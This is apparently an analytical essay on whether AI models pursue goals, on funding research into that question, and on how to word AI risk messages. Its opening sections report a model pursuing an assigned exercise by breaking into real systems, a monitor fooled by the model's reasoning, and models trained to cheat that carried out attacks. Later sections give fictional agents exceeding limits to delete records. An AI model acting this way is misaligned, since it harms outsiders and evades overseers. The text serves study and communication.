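Two kinds of explanation remain now that an honest mistake has been largely ruled out. The purely mechanical explanation is that the model extends its recent text, so after many steps toward an intrusion, the most likely next step is another one. The goal-based explanation is that the model takes steps because they bring the assigned task closer to completion. Three of Anthropic's experiments help to compare these explanations.

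| Experiment | Mechanical prediction | Goal-based prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind the model which systems the exercise covers, then let it take up to three more turns | The reminder loses force as newer text piles up | The reminder works about equally well at any distance | The model stopped in 90% of reruns right after the reminder, and in 40% after three turns |
| State unmistakably that the systems are real | The model stops or repeats itself | The model looks for another way to finish the task | It gave up the original route every time, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
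| Train a model on tasks that reward cheating, then set a simulated exercise that it can't complete honestly | Little change, because the exercise looks unlike the training | The habit of getting the result by any means carries over | This model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and Anthropic's ordinary models never did |

The fading reminder supports the mechanical account, and Anthropic suspects that the same momentum contributed to the biased reasoning. The search for an alternative supports the goal-based account. So does the original incident, in which Mythos 5 kept changing its methods over hundreds of steps when earlier ones failed, which plain repetition doesn't explain.

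The model probably learned this from text and training in which persistence was rewarded, as a defender of the mechanical account can reply, and the habit of cheating probably spread in the same way. But this explanation includes a learned tendency to find new means to the same end, which is enough to support the goal-based account. Any software that can be described as having goals must also have a mechanical explanation. A chess program, for example, pursues checkmate by doing arithmetic.

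The two accounts suggest different fixes. If momentum is the problem, engineers can repeat the limits often or make the model start afresh. If training has taught the model to finish tasks no matter what, they need to change what training rewards. Knowing about the biased reasoning also let the researchers find a weakness in one of Anthropic's safeguards, a second model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous behavior. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the transcript, it flagged about half.

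### Using the word "goal" without claiming consciousness

In this research, a system counts as having a goal if it tends to bring about a particular result from many starting points and switches methods when one fails. A chess program meets this definition, whether or not it wants to win, because it works toward checkmate against any defense. Researchers can test for such a goal by blocking one route to the result or changing the reward. Neither this definition nor the minimal notion of intent that Carroll and colleagues use to define manipulation requires consciousness.

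Critics still have a good reason to avoid the word "goal". In the first experiment by Pauketat and colleagues, one group read that the imaginary assistant Corion was autonomous and had changed its goal from doing calculations to reading about wind and heat. Although the description concerned independence rather than feelings, these readers rated Corion's capacity for sensations and feelings about 30 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than readers who learned that Corion could not act independently. A writer who uses "goal" to mean only persistence may therefore lead readers to imagine that a system has an inner life.

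The word can also suggest a more lasting aim than the evidence supports. Mythos 5 got its aim from the exercise, and Anthropic found no sign that the model brought one with it. Researchers who worry about loss of control fear that future models will have lasting aims of their own, and these incidents don't show that any current model does.

A speaker can avoid both misunderstandings by describing what happened: "During the exercise, the model kept pursuing its assigned task despite strong evidence that this would harm outsiders." Someone who thinks language models understand nothing could accept that sentence. The sentence also doesn't help a company use "loss of control" as a legal excuse, because the company chose the task and the training.

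### Do people who deny goals care less about the danger?

The closest evidence on the hypothesis comes from a survey of experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. Respondents who expected future AI systems to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Those who expected advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation were more inclined to prioritize safety research.

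This pattern fits the hypothesis, but Field measured concern rather than willingness to pay. The hypothesis is also about people who think AI is dangerous but deny that it has goals, whereas most of the experts in the "tool" group seem to have doubted the danger.

Many experts didn't fit the pattern. In Field's sample, 37% agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% (0.37 + 0.77 − 1) agreed with both, which is more than a third of those who denied goals. Industry respondents agreed most strongly with the tool statement and disagreed most strongly that safety work wastes time, though they were only about a sixth of the sample.

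The general public seldom gives AI's lack of goals as a reason for indifference. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey, apparently from 2023, that asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 31% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their explanations. The most common, at 36%, was that other problems matter more, while 22% said AI was not a threat yet and 9% said it would stay under human control. Only 5% said AI was not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough to do harm.

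One of these respondents thought AI unlikely to have a reason to take over because it has no emotions. The chess program is a counterexample to this inference. Respondents gave only the reasons that came to mind, and the question wasn't about money. Still, if people were unconcerned mainly because they deny that AI has goals, more respondents should have given that reason.

An older experiment suggests that believing a machine is autonomous can reduce support for research. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing tasks. They presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots felt more threatened by robots in general and were more opposed to robotics research. Worries about jobs, resources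 and safety seemed to explain much of this opposition, and a sense that robots threaten human uniqueness explained some of it.

The result doesn't refute the hypothesis, because robotics research mostly produces more capable robots. A frightened viewer could oppose that research and still want to fund studies of why a robot disregards commands. But anyone raising money for research into AI goals should take the result seriously, because if the public doesn't distinguish between building AI and investigating it, convincing people that AI has goals could reduce support for both. Stressing the danger can also reduce confidence in safety testing, as the danger text did in Hou and colleagues' experiment.

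### What the public is willing to fund

A limited search found no survey, willingness-to-pay study or choice experiment that isolates research into model goals. The nearest questions are about broader kinds of work.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 61% supported research involving AI, 52% supported industry funding for it, and 47% supported federal funding, which 32% opposed. These questions cover everything from medical imaging to more powerful chatbots, so a person who fears AI might answer no to all of them and still want safety research.

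The survey also asked whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do," and 42% agreed. Of the survey's statements, this comes closest to denying that AI has goals. Eom and colleagues would have to publish how these answers overlap with those on research funding to show whether people who agreed are less willing to fund research. Even then, the statement would be an imperfect measure, because a model that pursues an assigned task too far is in a sense doing what it was told.

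AIPI (2025), an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,228 Americans, came closer to asking about money. It told respondents that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then home to the US AI Safety Institute, was short of federal funds, and asked about a proposed foundation that could accept private and philanthropic money to support the agency. Of the respondents, 43% supported the proposal, 18% opposed it and 39% were unsure. The proposal mentioned no cost to taxpayers, and the agency does much besides AI safety.

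*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much a society should pay to avoid catastrophe. In its model, an ideal planner would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to eliminate an immediate 10% risk of extinction. This result follows from the model's assumptions about how much people value the future. It isn't evidence that voters would pay anything close to that amount, or that any research program could eliminate the risk.

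Support for regulation doesn't reliably indicate support for research funding either. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support regulating it, and that those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Support for funding could follow a different pattern. Someone who trusts the companies might prefer research to rules, while someone who wants a ban might see no point in studying systems they think should not exist.

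A choice experiment could measure willingness to fund directly. Researchers would offer people a series of choices between a research program with a yearly tax cost and no program, and vary the cost. In a common statistical model,

P(choose the program) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − bc)),

where c is the cost in dollars, a measures how much people value the program and b how much they mind paying. The average person is equally likely to accept or refuse when c = a/b. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.03, that happens at $20 a year. At $50, only about 29% would accept.

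The researchers should describe the same program in two ways and randomly assign each respondent one description. One would promise to "find out what goals AI models have," and the other to "find out why AI models break their instructions." If people who deny that AI has goals would pay $5 for the first and $20 for the second, they object to the word "goals," which a fundraiser can easily avoid. If they would pay $5 for either and everybody else would pay $20, the hypothesis looks much stronger. To show that the denial causes the difference, the researchers would also have to change some people's beliefs about whether AI has goals and see whether their answers changed.

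### Comparing the budgets

In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists rated 105 areas of research into AI reliability and security. The paper describes funding as having grown in recent years but still too small for the scale and urgency of the problem. People who work in a field usually think it needs more money, so a funder would want to see specific amounts.

In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Pearls and Irritations, April 2026), an Australian member of parliament argued for spending up to A$100 million a year on the country's AI Safety Institute, or about A$1 in every A$7,350 of the federal budget. In late 2024, technology companies planned to spend about US$250 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than 2,500 times as much.

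That comparison is lopsided because it sets one country's proposal against the plans of global companies, whose data centers also serve paying customers. The Australian argument is also partly about building an industry. Neither figure measures what the UK AI Security Institute, US agencies or private foundations currently spend on research into model goals.

Anyone comparing those budgets should give the year of each figure and state whether the money has been promised, awarded or spent. A government institute's total may include tests for weapons expertise, which measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to pursue. Company spending is the hardest to classify. When Anthropic trains a model to accept that a task is impossible, the training both makes the model safer and develops the company's product, so its cost could be counted as either safety or product spending.

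### Objections to paying for it

Critics can fairly complain that this research benefits the companies, which can use it to build agents that customers will trust, and that public funding would spare them the expense. A company that investigates itself also controls the evidence. Anthropic's first account made the incidents look more like an accident than a fault in its models, and outsiders could not have rerun the experiments that overturned that account.

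This is a better argument for independent research than for no research. Anthropic has agreed to let the research organization METR investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks. Public funders could pay for such investigators, who don't depend on the product's success, and require the company to pay for access and repairs.

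Another objection is that studying a product's "goals" makes it sound more powerful than it is, much as Luccioni and LaCroix argue that alarm about AI advertises it. Some proposals probably deserve this criticism. But Anthropic's findings were less dramatic than talk of rogue AI suggests. Each run involved a single model working on its assigned task, and a short reminder of the limits usually stopped Mythos 5 if it was recent enough. Without such research, the public would have to rely on either the company's first explanation or the headlines.

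The most common reason Americans gave Rethink Priorities, that other problems matter more, is also the hardest objection to answer. A funder with a fixed budget who pays for research into model goals has less money left to help people AI already harms. But the research helps some of those people too. Sycophancy comes from training that rewards agreement, so finding out what a chatbot has learned to pursue, and changing it, would protect people who use chatbots today. The fading reminder also suggests a test for companion apps. If an instruction can lose much of its effect within three turns, researchers should check whether an instruction about suicidal users still works after 900 messages.

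The reply fails for other present harms. Research into model goals would not reduce the water that data centers use or raise the pay of the people who label training data, and it would do little about a crude program that scores job applicants. A funder who cares most about those harms has good reason to spend the money elsewhere.

A skeptic can also doubt that the methods are good enough. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how badly its models could behave. The researchers relied heavily on other language models to grade the results, and one of their tools for reading a model's internal activity sometimes produces made-up explanations. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. But the testing software was set up to provoke such actions, and any model that concluded it was in a simulation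 was correct. These weaknesses justify work on better methods and are also a reason to start with small grants.

### Criteria for a funding proposal

Someone who thinks AI is overrated and someone who expects it to surpass people could judge a proposal by the same questions:

- Does it name a system and a behavior that anyone could observe, so that the plan still makes sense with the word "goal" removed?
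- Would the results be useful if the system has nothing resembling goals? In the formula above, p would then be zero, so the project needs some value that doesn't depend on p.
- Do the researchers state in advance which results would favor a simpler mechanical explanation?
- Will they change something, such as the training or the instructions, and test whether the behavior changes in situations they did not train on?
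- Is the problem important, and is this team likely to make progress on it? *Expert Survey* had specialists rate research areas on both points.
- Can the researchers publish whatever they find, including that nothing is wrong, without the company's permission?
- Does the company pay for the part that mainly improves its own product?
- What would the same money achieve against a harm that AI is already causing?

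A proposal to test whether safety instructions lose their effect during long conversations would appeal to both skeptics and believers. For example, a university team might ask for $1 million to run five companion chatbots through thousands of simulated conversations, placing the instruction about suicidal users at different distances from the crisis. Skeptics would get a safety test of a product that teenagers use, and believers would learn how well a model keeps to its limits over a long task. Both should reject the proposal if the chatbot companies insisted on approving the results before publication.

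## Writing a risk message that is accurate about both capability and harm

Once researchers have tested an AI system, somebody has to explain the results to parents, legislators or newspaper readers. A writer can draft such a message in six steps:

1. Name the system and the date, since "AI" could mean anything from a chatbot to face matching. A date lets readers see later that the warning may be old.
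2. Say what the system can do and how reliably it does it. Give its best result and its failure rate on ordinary tasks, which can be far apart. Don't deny any ability that the harm requires.
3. Name the harm and who suffers it, in absolute numbers if there are any. In 1995 British regulators warned that some contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000, but many women stopped taking the pill. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues link the scare to an estimated 13,000 additional abortions the following year.
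4. Explain how the harm arises, including what people contribute to it.
5. Say who can prevent it, starting with whoever has the most control, and what the reader can do.
6. State the uncertainty, with a range if there is one. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues (2020), a numerical range around a figure reduced people's trust in it only slightly. A vague remark that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more.

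### Warnings that give people nothing to do

The fifth step matters because fear alone often fails to make people act. In 1965 Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The more frightening booklets made students keener on vaccination but had no clear effect on whether they got it. Some students also received a map showing the health center and advice on planning a time to go. About 28% of them got the injection, compared with 3% of the others. Each group had only about 30 people, so these percentages are rough.

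The communication researcher Kim Witte explains such results by whether people think they can respond effectively. In her account, people try to control a danger if they see an effective response, but otherwise they control their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. Evidence for the second reaction is mixed. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 127 papers on frightening messages and found that they generally worked as intended, with about twice the effect when they told people what to do. Even without such advice, the messages did not backfire on average.

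A parent can act on a warning about a companion app the same evening, but one person can do very little about a model escaping human control. Writers warning about that risk can name the bill or company decision that would reduce it, and admit that one letter to a legislator will have a small effect. They should not invent a task to make readers feel better.

### Three ways to word the same event

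Suppose Dunmore, a freight company, uses an AI agent to repair its booking software and tells the agent to change only a test copy. After several failures, the agent finds a password, logs in to a pharmacy chain's computers and deletes 1,400 delivery records. A writer could describe this in mechanical terms, in human-like terms, or in human-like terms that the writer defines.

| Wording | Example | Gain | Loss |
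|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | "The software output commands that used a stored password and deleted 1,400 records." | Implies no inner life and is easy to check against a log | Gives little idea of what the software may do next time |
| Human-like | "The AI wanted to finish the job, so it decided to ignore its orders." | Is short, and warns readers that the agent may try another route | Implies desire and defiance, and blames the program |
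| Human-like, defined | "The agent pursued its goal outside its limits, meaning that it kept switching methods until the repair worked." | Keeps the warning and can be proved wrong | Is longer, and readers may remember "goal" but forget the definition |

Inie, Zukerman and Bender argue for mechanical wording in *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* (First Monday, February 2026). According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, they sort human-like wording into eight categories: thinking, the products of thinking (such as skills), emotion, communication, agency, human roles such as "tutor", names and pronouns, and biological metaphors such as "seeing". They warn that such wording can lead people to trust a system too much, overestimate what else it can do and lose track of who is at fault, and that some groups may suffer more than others.

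They propose replacements for many terms. "Artificial intelligence" becomes "probabilistic automation", "image recognition" becomes "image labeling", and "answer" becomes "output". They would write that a model "reflects" bias rather than "shows" it, and that "the students used ChatGPT" rather than "ChatGPT assisted students".

The last replacement is accurate because the students chose to use ChatGPT. The same wording doesn't work for the pharmacy records. "Dunmore used the agent to delete the records" would be false, because Dunmore had told the agent to leave everything but the test copy alone. "An agent that Dunmore was running deleted the records" names the company without implying that it intended the deletion. Mechanical wording can also leave out a company. Inie and colleagues would replace "the model consumes data" with "data is used in setting model weights", which omits who used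 the data.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, recommend writing what a system is "good for" rather than what it is "good at", because "good at" suggests that it has skills. Downes (2026), who writes about online education, thought this a small difference. He doubted that describing things in human terms fools anyone, since people also do it with pets, appliances and the weather. The experiment by Hou and colleagues supports him, but only for a single reading. "Good for" has a bigger drawback in a warning, because readers need to know if an agent is good at finding weaknesses in networks, whatever anyone considers it good for.

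Human-like words can also predict behavior more compactly than a list of outputs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this for the word "belief". They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need a kidney test, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. For each case they used 16 prompts, which asked for probabilities, decisions and responses to bets. They then tried to summarize all of a model's responses to a case with one number, z, between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula was

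log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z),

where α and β depend on the prompt and β is positive, so a stronger "belief" always makes "yes" more likely. For the most capable models, a z estimated from some responses predicted the others well, putting roughly 80% to 95% of pairs in the right order. For weaker models it did much worse. "The model treats this patient as probably ill" is therefore a useful summary for a strong model and can mislead for a weak one.

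The "belief" also depended on the conversation. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from the line of reasoning they followed. A writer should therefore report a model's conclusion in a particular run and avoid writing "ChatGPT believes". Smolin and Wilder did not test the word "goal", and they don't claim that models form beliefs as people do.

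*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, extends the argument to goals. It compares a language model to an author who writes a character, the assistant that users talk to. It cites experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also made it express a desire to harm humans. This did not happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code was essentially the same. The difference can be explained by asking what kind of character would write the code, but not by describing the code itself. A programmer who sabotages code is probably malicious, unless someone asked for insecure code and the programmer is following instructions.

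The comparison works less well for some mistakes. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologized. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the limits of the "author", but say they are unsure how complete their account is.

Adding a definition solves only part of the problem. In an abstract reproduced in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni argue that terms such as "hallucination" and "agent" have both a narrow technical meaning and a human one. Research papers that use such terms can mislead journalists. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) discusses a test in which models did better than chance at telling whether a transcript came from an evaluation. The researchers called this "evaluation awareness". A journalist should describe what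 the models did without using the word "awareness".

Mechanical wording is usually best for describing what happened, and a defined term such as "goal" is useful for describing what a system tends to do next. The writer should define the term in the sentence that introduces it and not use its wider meaning later.

### Three messages rewritten

The school, apps, companies and bill in these messages are fictional. The research, the lawsuits and the break-ins of July 2026 are real.

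**A school's warning to parents, before:**

> AI companions are just autocomplete. They understand nothing, yet they are manipulating our children and destroying their mental health. Parents must wake up before it is too late.

**After:**

> Many of our students use Juno, a companion app from Juno Labs. As of December 2026, Juno can keep up a warm, personal conversation for hours, but it is less reliable in a crisis. When our counselors sent it ten messages hinting at self-harm last month, it offered a helpline seven times and carried on chatting three times. Chatbots often agree with their users, because companies train them partly on what users like. If your child complains about a friend, Juno may take your child's side and make the quarrel worse. Researchers have also found that companion apps often answer "goodbye" with an appeal to guilt, which keeps people talking. Most children who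 use these apps will not come to serious harm. Some families blame a chatbot for a child's suicide, but nobody knows how often chatbots contribute to one. We have sent our results to Juno Labs, which can change how the app responds. We suggest asking your child to show you Juno this evening, and listening before you judge. If your child mentions self-harm, we urge you to call or text 988, at any hour.

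The changes correct these faults:

- "AI companions" named no product, company or date.
- "Just autocomplete" could make parents think the app too crude to hold a child's attention, when the harm depends on its doing so.
- "Manipulating" didn't tell parents what to look for. The new version describes two habits they can recognize.
- "Destroying their mental health" went far beyond the evidence.
- "Wake up" gave parents nothing to do and asked nothing of the company.

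**A legislator's statement on frontier models, before:**

> These so-called intelligent machines are glorified autocomplete. They cannot plan or reason. Yet they have gone rogue, they are hacking our companies, and they may soon wipe us out. We must hold AI accountable.

**After:**

> In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. The best models are highly capable but not fully reliable. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten research problems in mathematics without human help, but in November, researchers reported that even the best models sometimes get easy questions wrong. The next break-in could expose the records of any business or hospital with an internet connection. Whether or not it has feelings, a model needs a task, the skill to find a weakness and access to a network to break in, and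 its developer can control all three. My bill would require the largest developers to let outside experts check that tests are sealed off from the internet, and to report every break-in to the attorney general within three days, even if nobody is hurt. I do not know whether a future model could escape human control. Experts disagree, and these break-ins do not settle the question, but the bill is worth passing either way. You can send my office comments on it until January 15.

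- "Cannot plan or reason" contradicted the warning about hacking. Test results with dates replace it.
- "Gone rogue" left out who was running the models and why.
- "May soon wipe us out" gave no mechanism. The new version treats loss of control as an open question and bases the bill on what has already happened.
- "Hold AI accountable" put a duty on software. The bill puts it on developers.

**A news report of an agent that exceeded its instructions, before:**

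> **Rogue AI defies orders, attacks pharmacies**
>
> An artificial intelligence decided to ignore its instructions on Tuesday and hacked a pharmacy chain. It wanted to finish its job at any cost. Experts see no cause for alarm, because the AI is not conscious.

**After:**

> **Hexley's AI agent deletes pharmacy records during repair for Dunmore Freight**
>
> An AI agent that Dunmore Freight was using to repair its booking software logged in to a pharmacy chain's computers on Tuesday, December 1, and deleted 1,400 delivery records. Eleven pharmacies received medicines a day late. Dunmore had told the agent, Hexley's Mender 3, to change only a test copy of the software. After six failed repairs, recorded in its log, the agent found a password in a shared folder, used it to log in to the chain's system, and deleted the records that were causing the error. The agent pursued its goal outside its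 limits, but only in the sense that it kept switching methods until the repair worked. Dunmore could have kept the password out of the folder. Hexley could have made the agent ask a person before deleting anything, and promises to add that step by Friday. Until then, customers can turn off the agent's access to saved passwords. Hexley says Mender 3 completes 94% of repairs, but has not said how often the agent exceeds its limits. Nobody has yet explained why it did so on Tuesday.

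- "Rogue AI" and "decided to ignore" made the program the only culprit. The new version names both companies and says what each could have done.
- "Wanted" implied a desire. A defined use of "goal" replaces it.
- "Attacks pharmacies" suggested that the agent meant to hurt them. The new version gives the actual damage.
- "Not conscious" was no reason for calm, because another customer's agent could do the same thing tomorrow.

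### Signs that a draft has gone wrong

A sweeping word such as "all" can be a sign that a message denies capabilities AI now has. Bender's January 2026 encyclopedia article lists language models alongside chess programs and face matching, and describes them as separate systems that are "all purpose-built". That description fits a program that predicts protein shapes, but GPT-6 Astra can both prove theorems and operate a computer. A writer who repeated the phrase in a warning about agents would understate how many kinds of work one model can do.

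To check whether an alarming draft explains how the harm happens, a writer can try to complete the sentence "This happens when..." using only information from the draft. If the draft describes the harm only with words such as "terrifying" and "unprecedented", readers can't tell whether the warning applies to them.

Searching a draft for "the AI" and "the system" will find most misplaced blame. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that calling an output a system's "judgement" can dilute accountability, and that such wording can shape legal duties even when it never appears in a law. Environmental warnings can have the same fault. One of Bender and Inie's examples is "AI systems need more and more power every year", which omits the companies that build and run them.

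False reassurance often relies on a faulty inference, such as "It isn't conscious, so it can't turn on you." Something can do harm without being conscious, as a gas leak does. Facts such as a repaired flaw or a removed network connection would justify reassurance.

### Testing a message before release

A writer can begin by asking about 15 people from the intended audience to read the draft and explain it in their own words. If a fifth of all readers would misunderstand a sentence in the same way, the chance that at least one of 15 will do so is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. After reading the school's message, parents should be able to answer questions like these:

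- Capability: Which app is this about? What does it do well? If ten children hinted at self-harm, about how many times would you expect it to offer a helpline?
- Harm: How could the app make a child's life worse? Does the school think that most children who use it will be seriously harmed?
- Responsibility: Who can change how the app responds? What could you do this evening?

The writer should also ask readers whether the app has feelings, because they can infer something false that the message never stated. To check what readers believe about responsibility, the writer can adapt Hou and colleagues' ranking question and ask whether the child, Juno Labs or the app would be most to blame for a harmful reply.

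To compare two versions, the writer should randomly give each reader one of them and ask everyone the same questions. Suppose 60% of version A's readers and 70% of version B's can say who is able to prevent the harm. With n readers per version, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.7 × 0.3/n).

With 100 readers per version, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 13 points, so the gap could easily be chance. With 400 per version, the margin is about 6.6 points, and the same gap would be good evidence that version B is better on this question. A test needs about 350 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

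The writer should decide before the test what counts as a better message. The more frightening version may raise more concern but leave readers less accurately informed, for instance by convincing parents that most users become ill. If the versions differ in several ways, the test can show which one to publish but not which change helped. Since human-like wording made little difference in Hou and colleagues' experiment, a small organization should first test whether adding a mechanism or a company's name helps, and then whether "output" works better than "answer". Asking some readers again a week later would show whether they still remember what to do.
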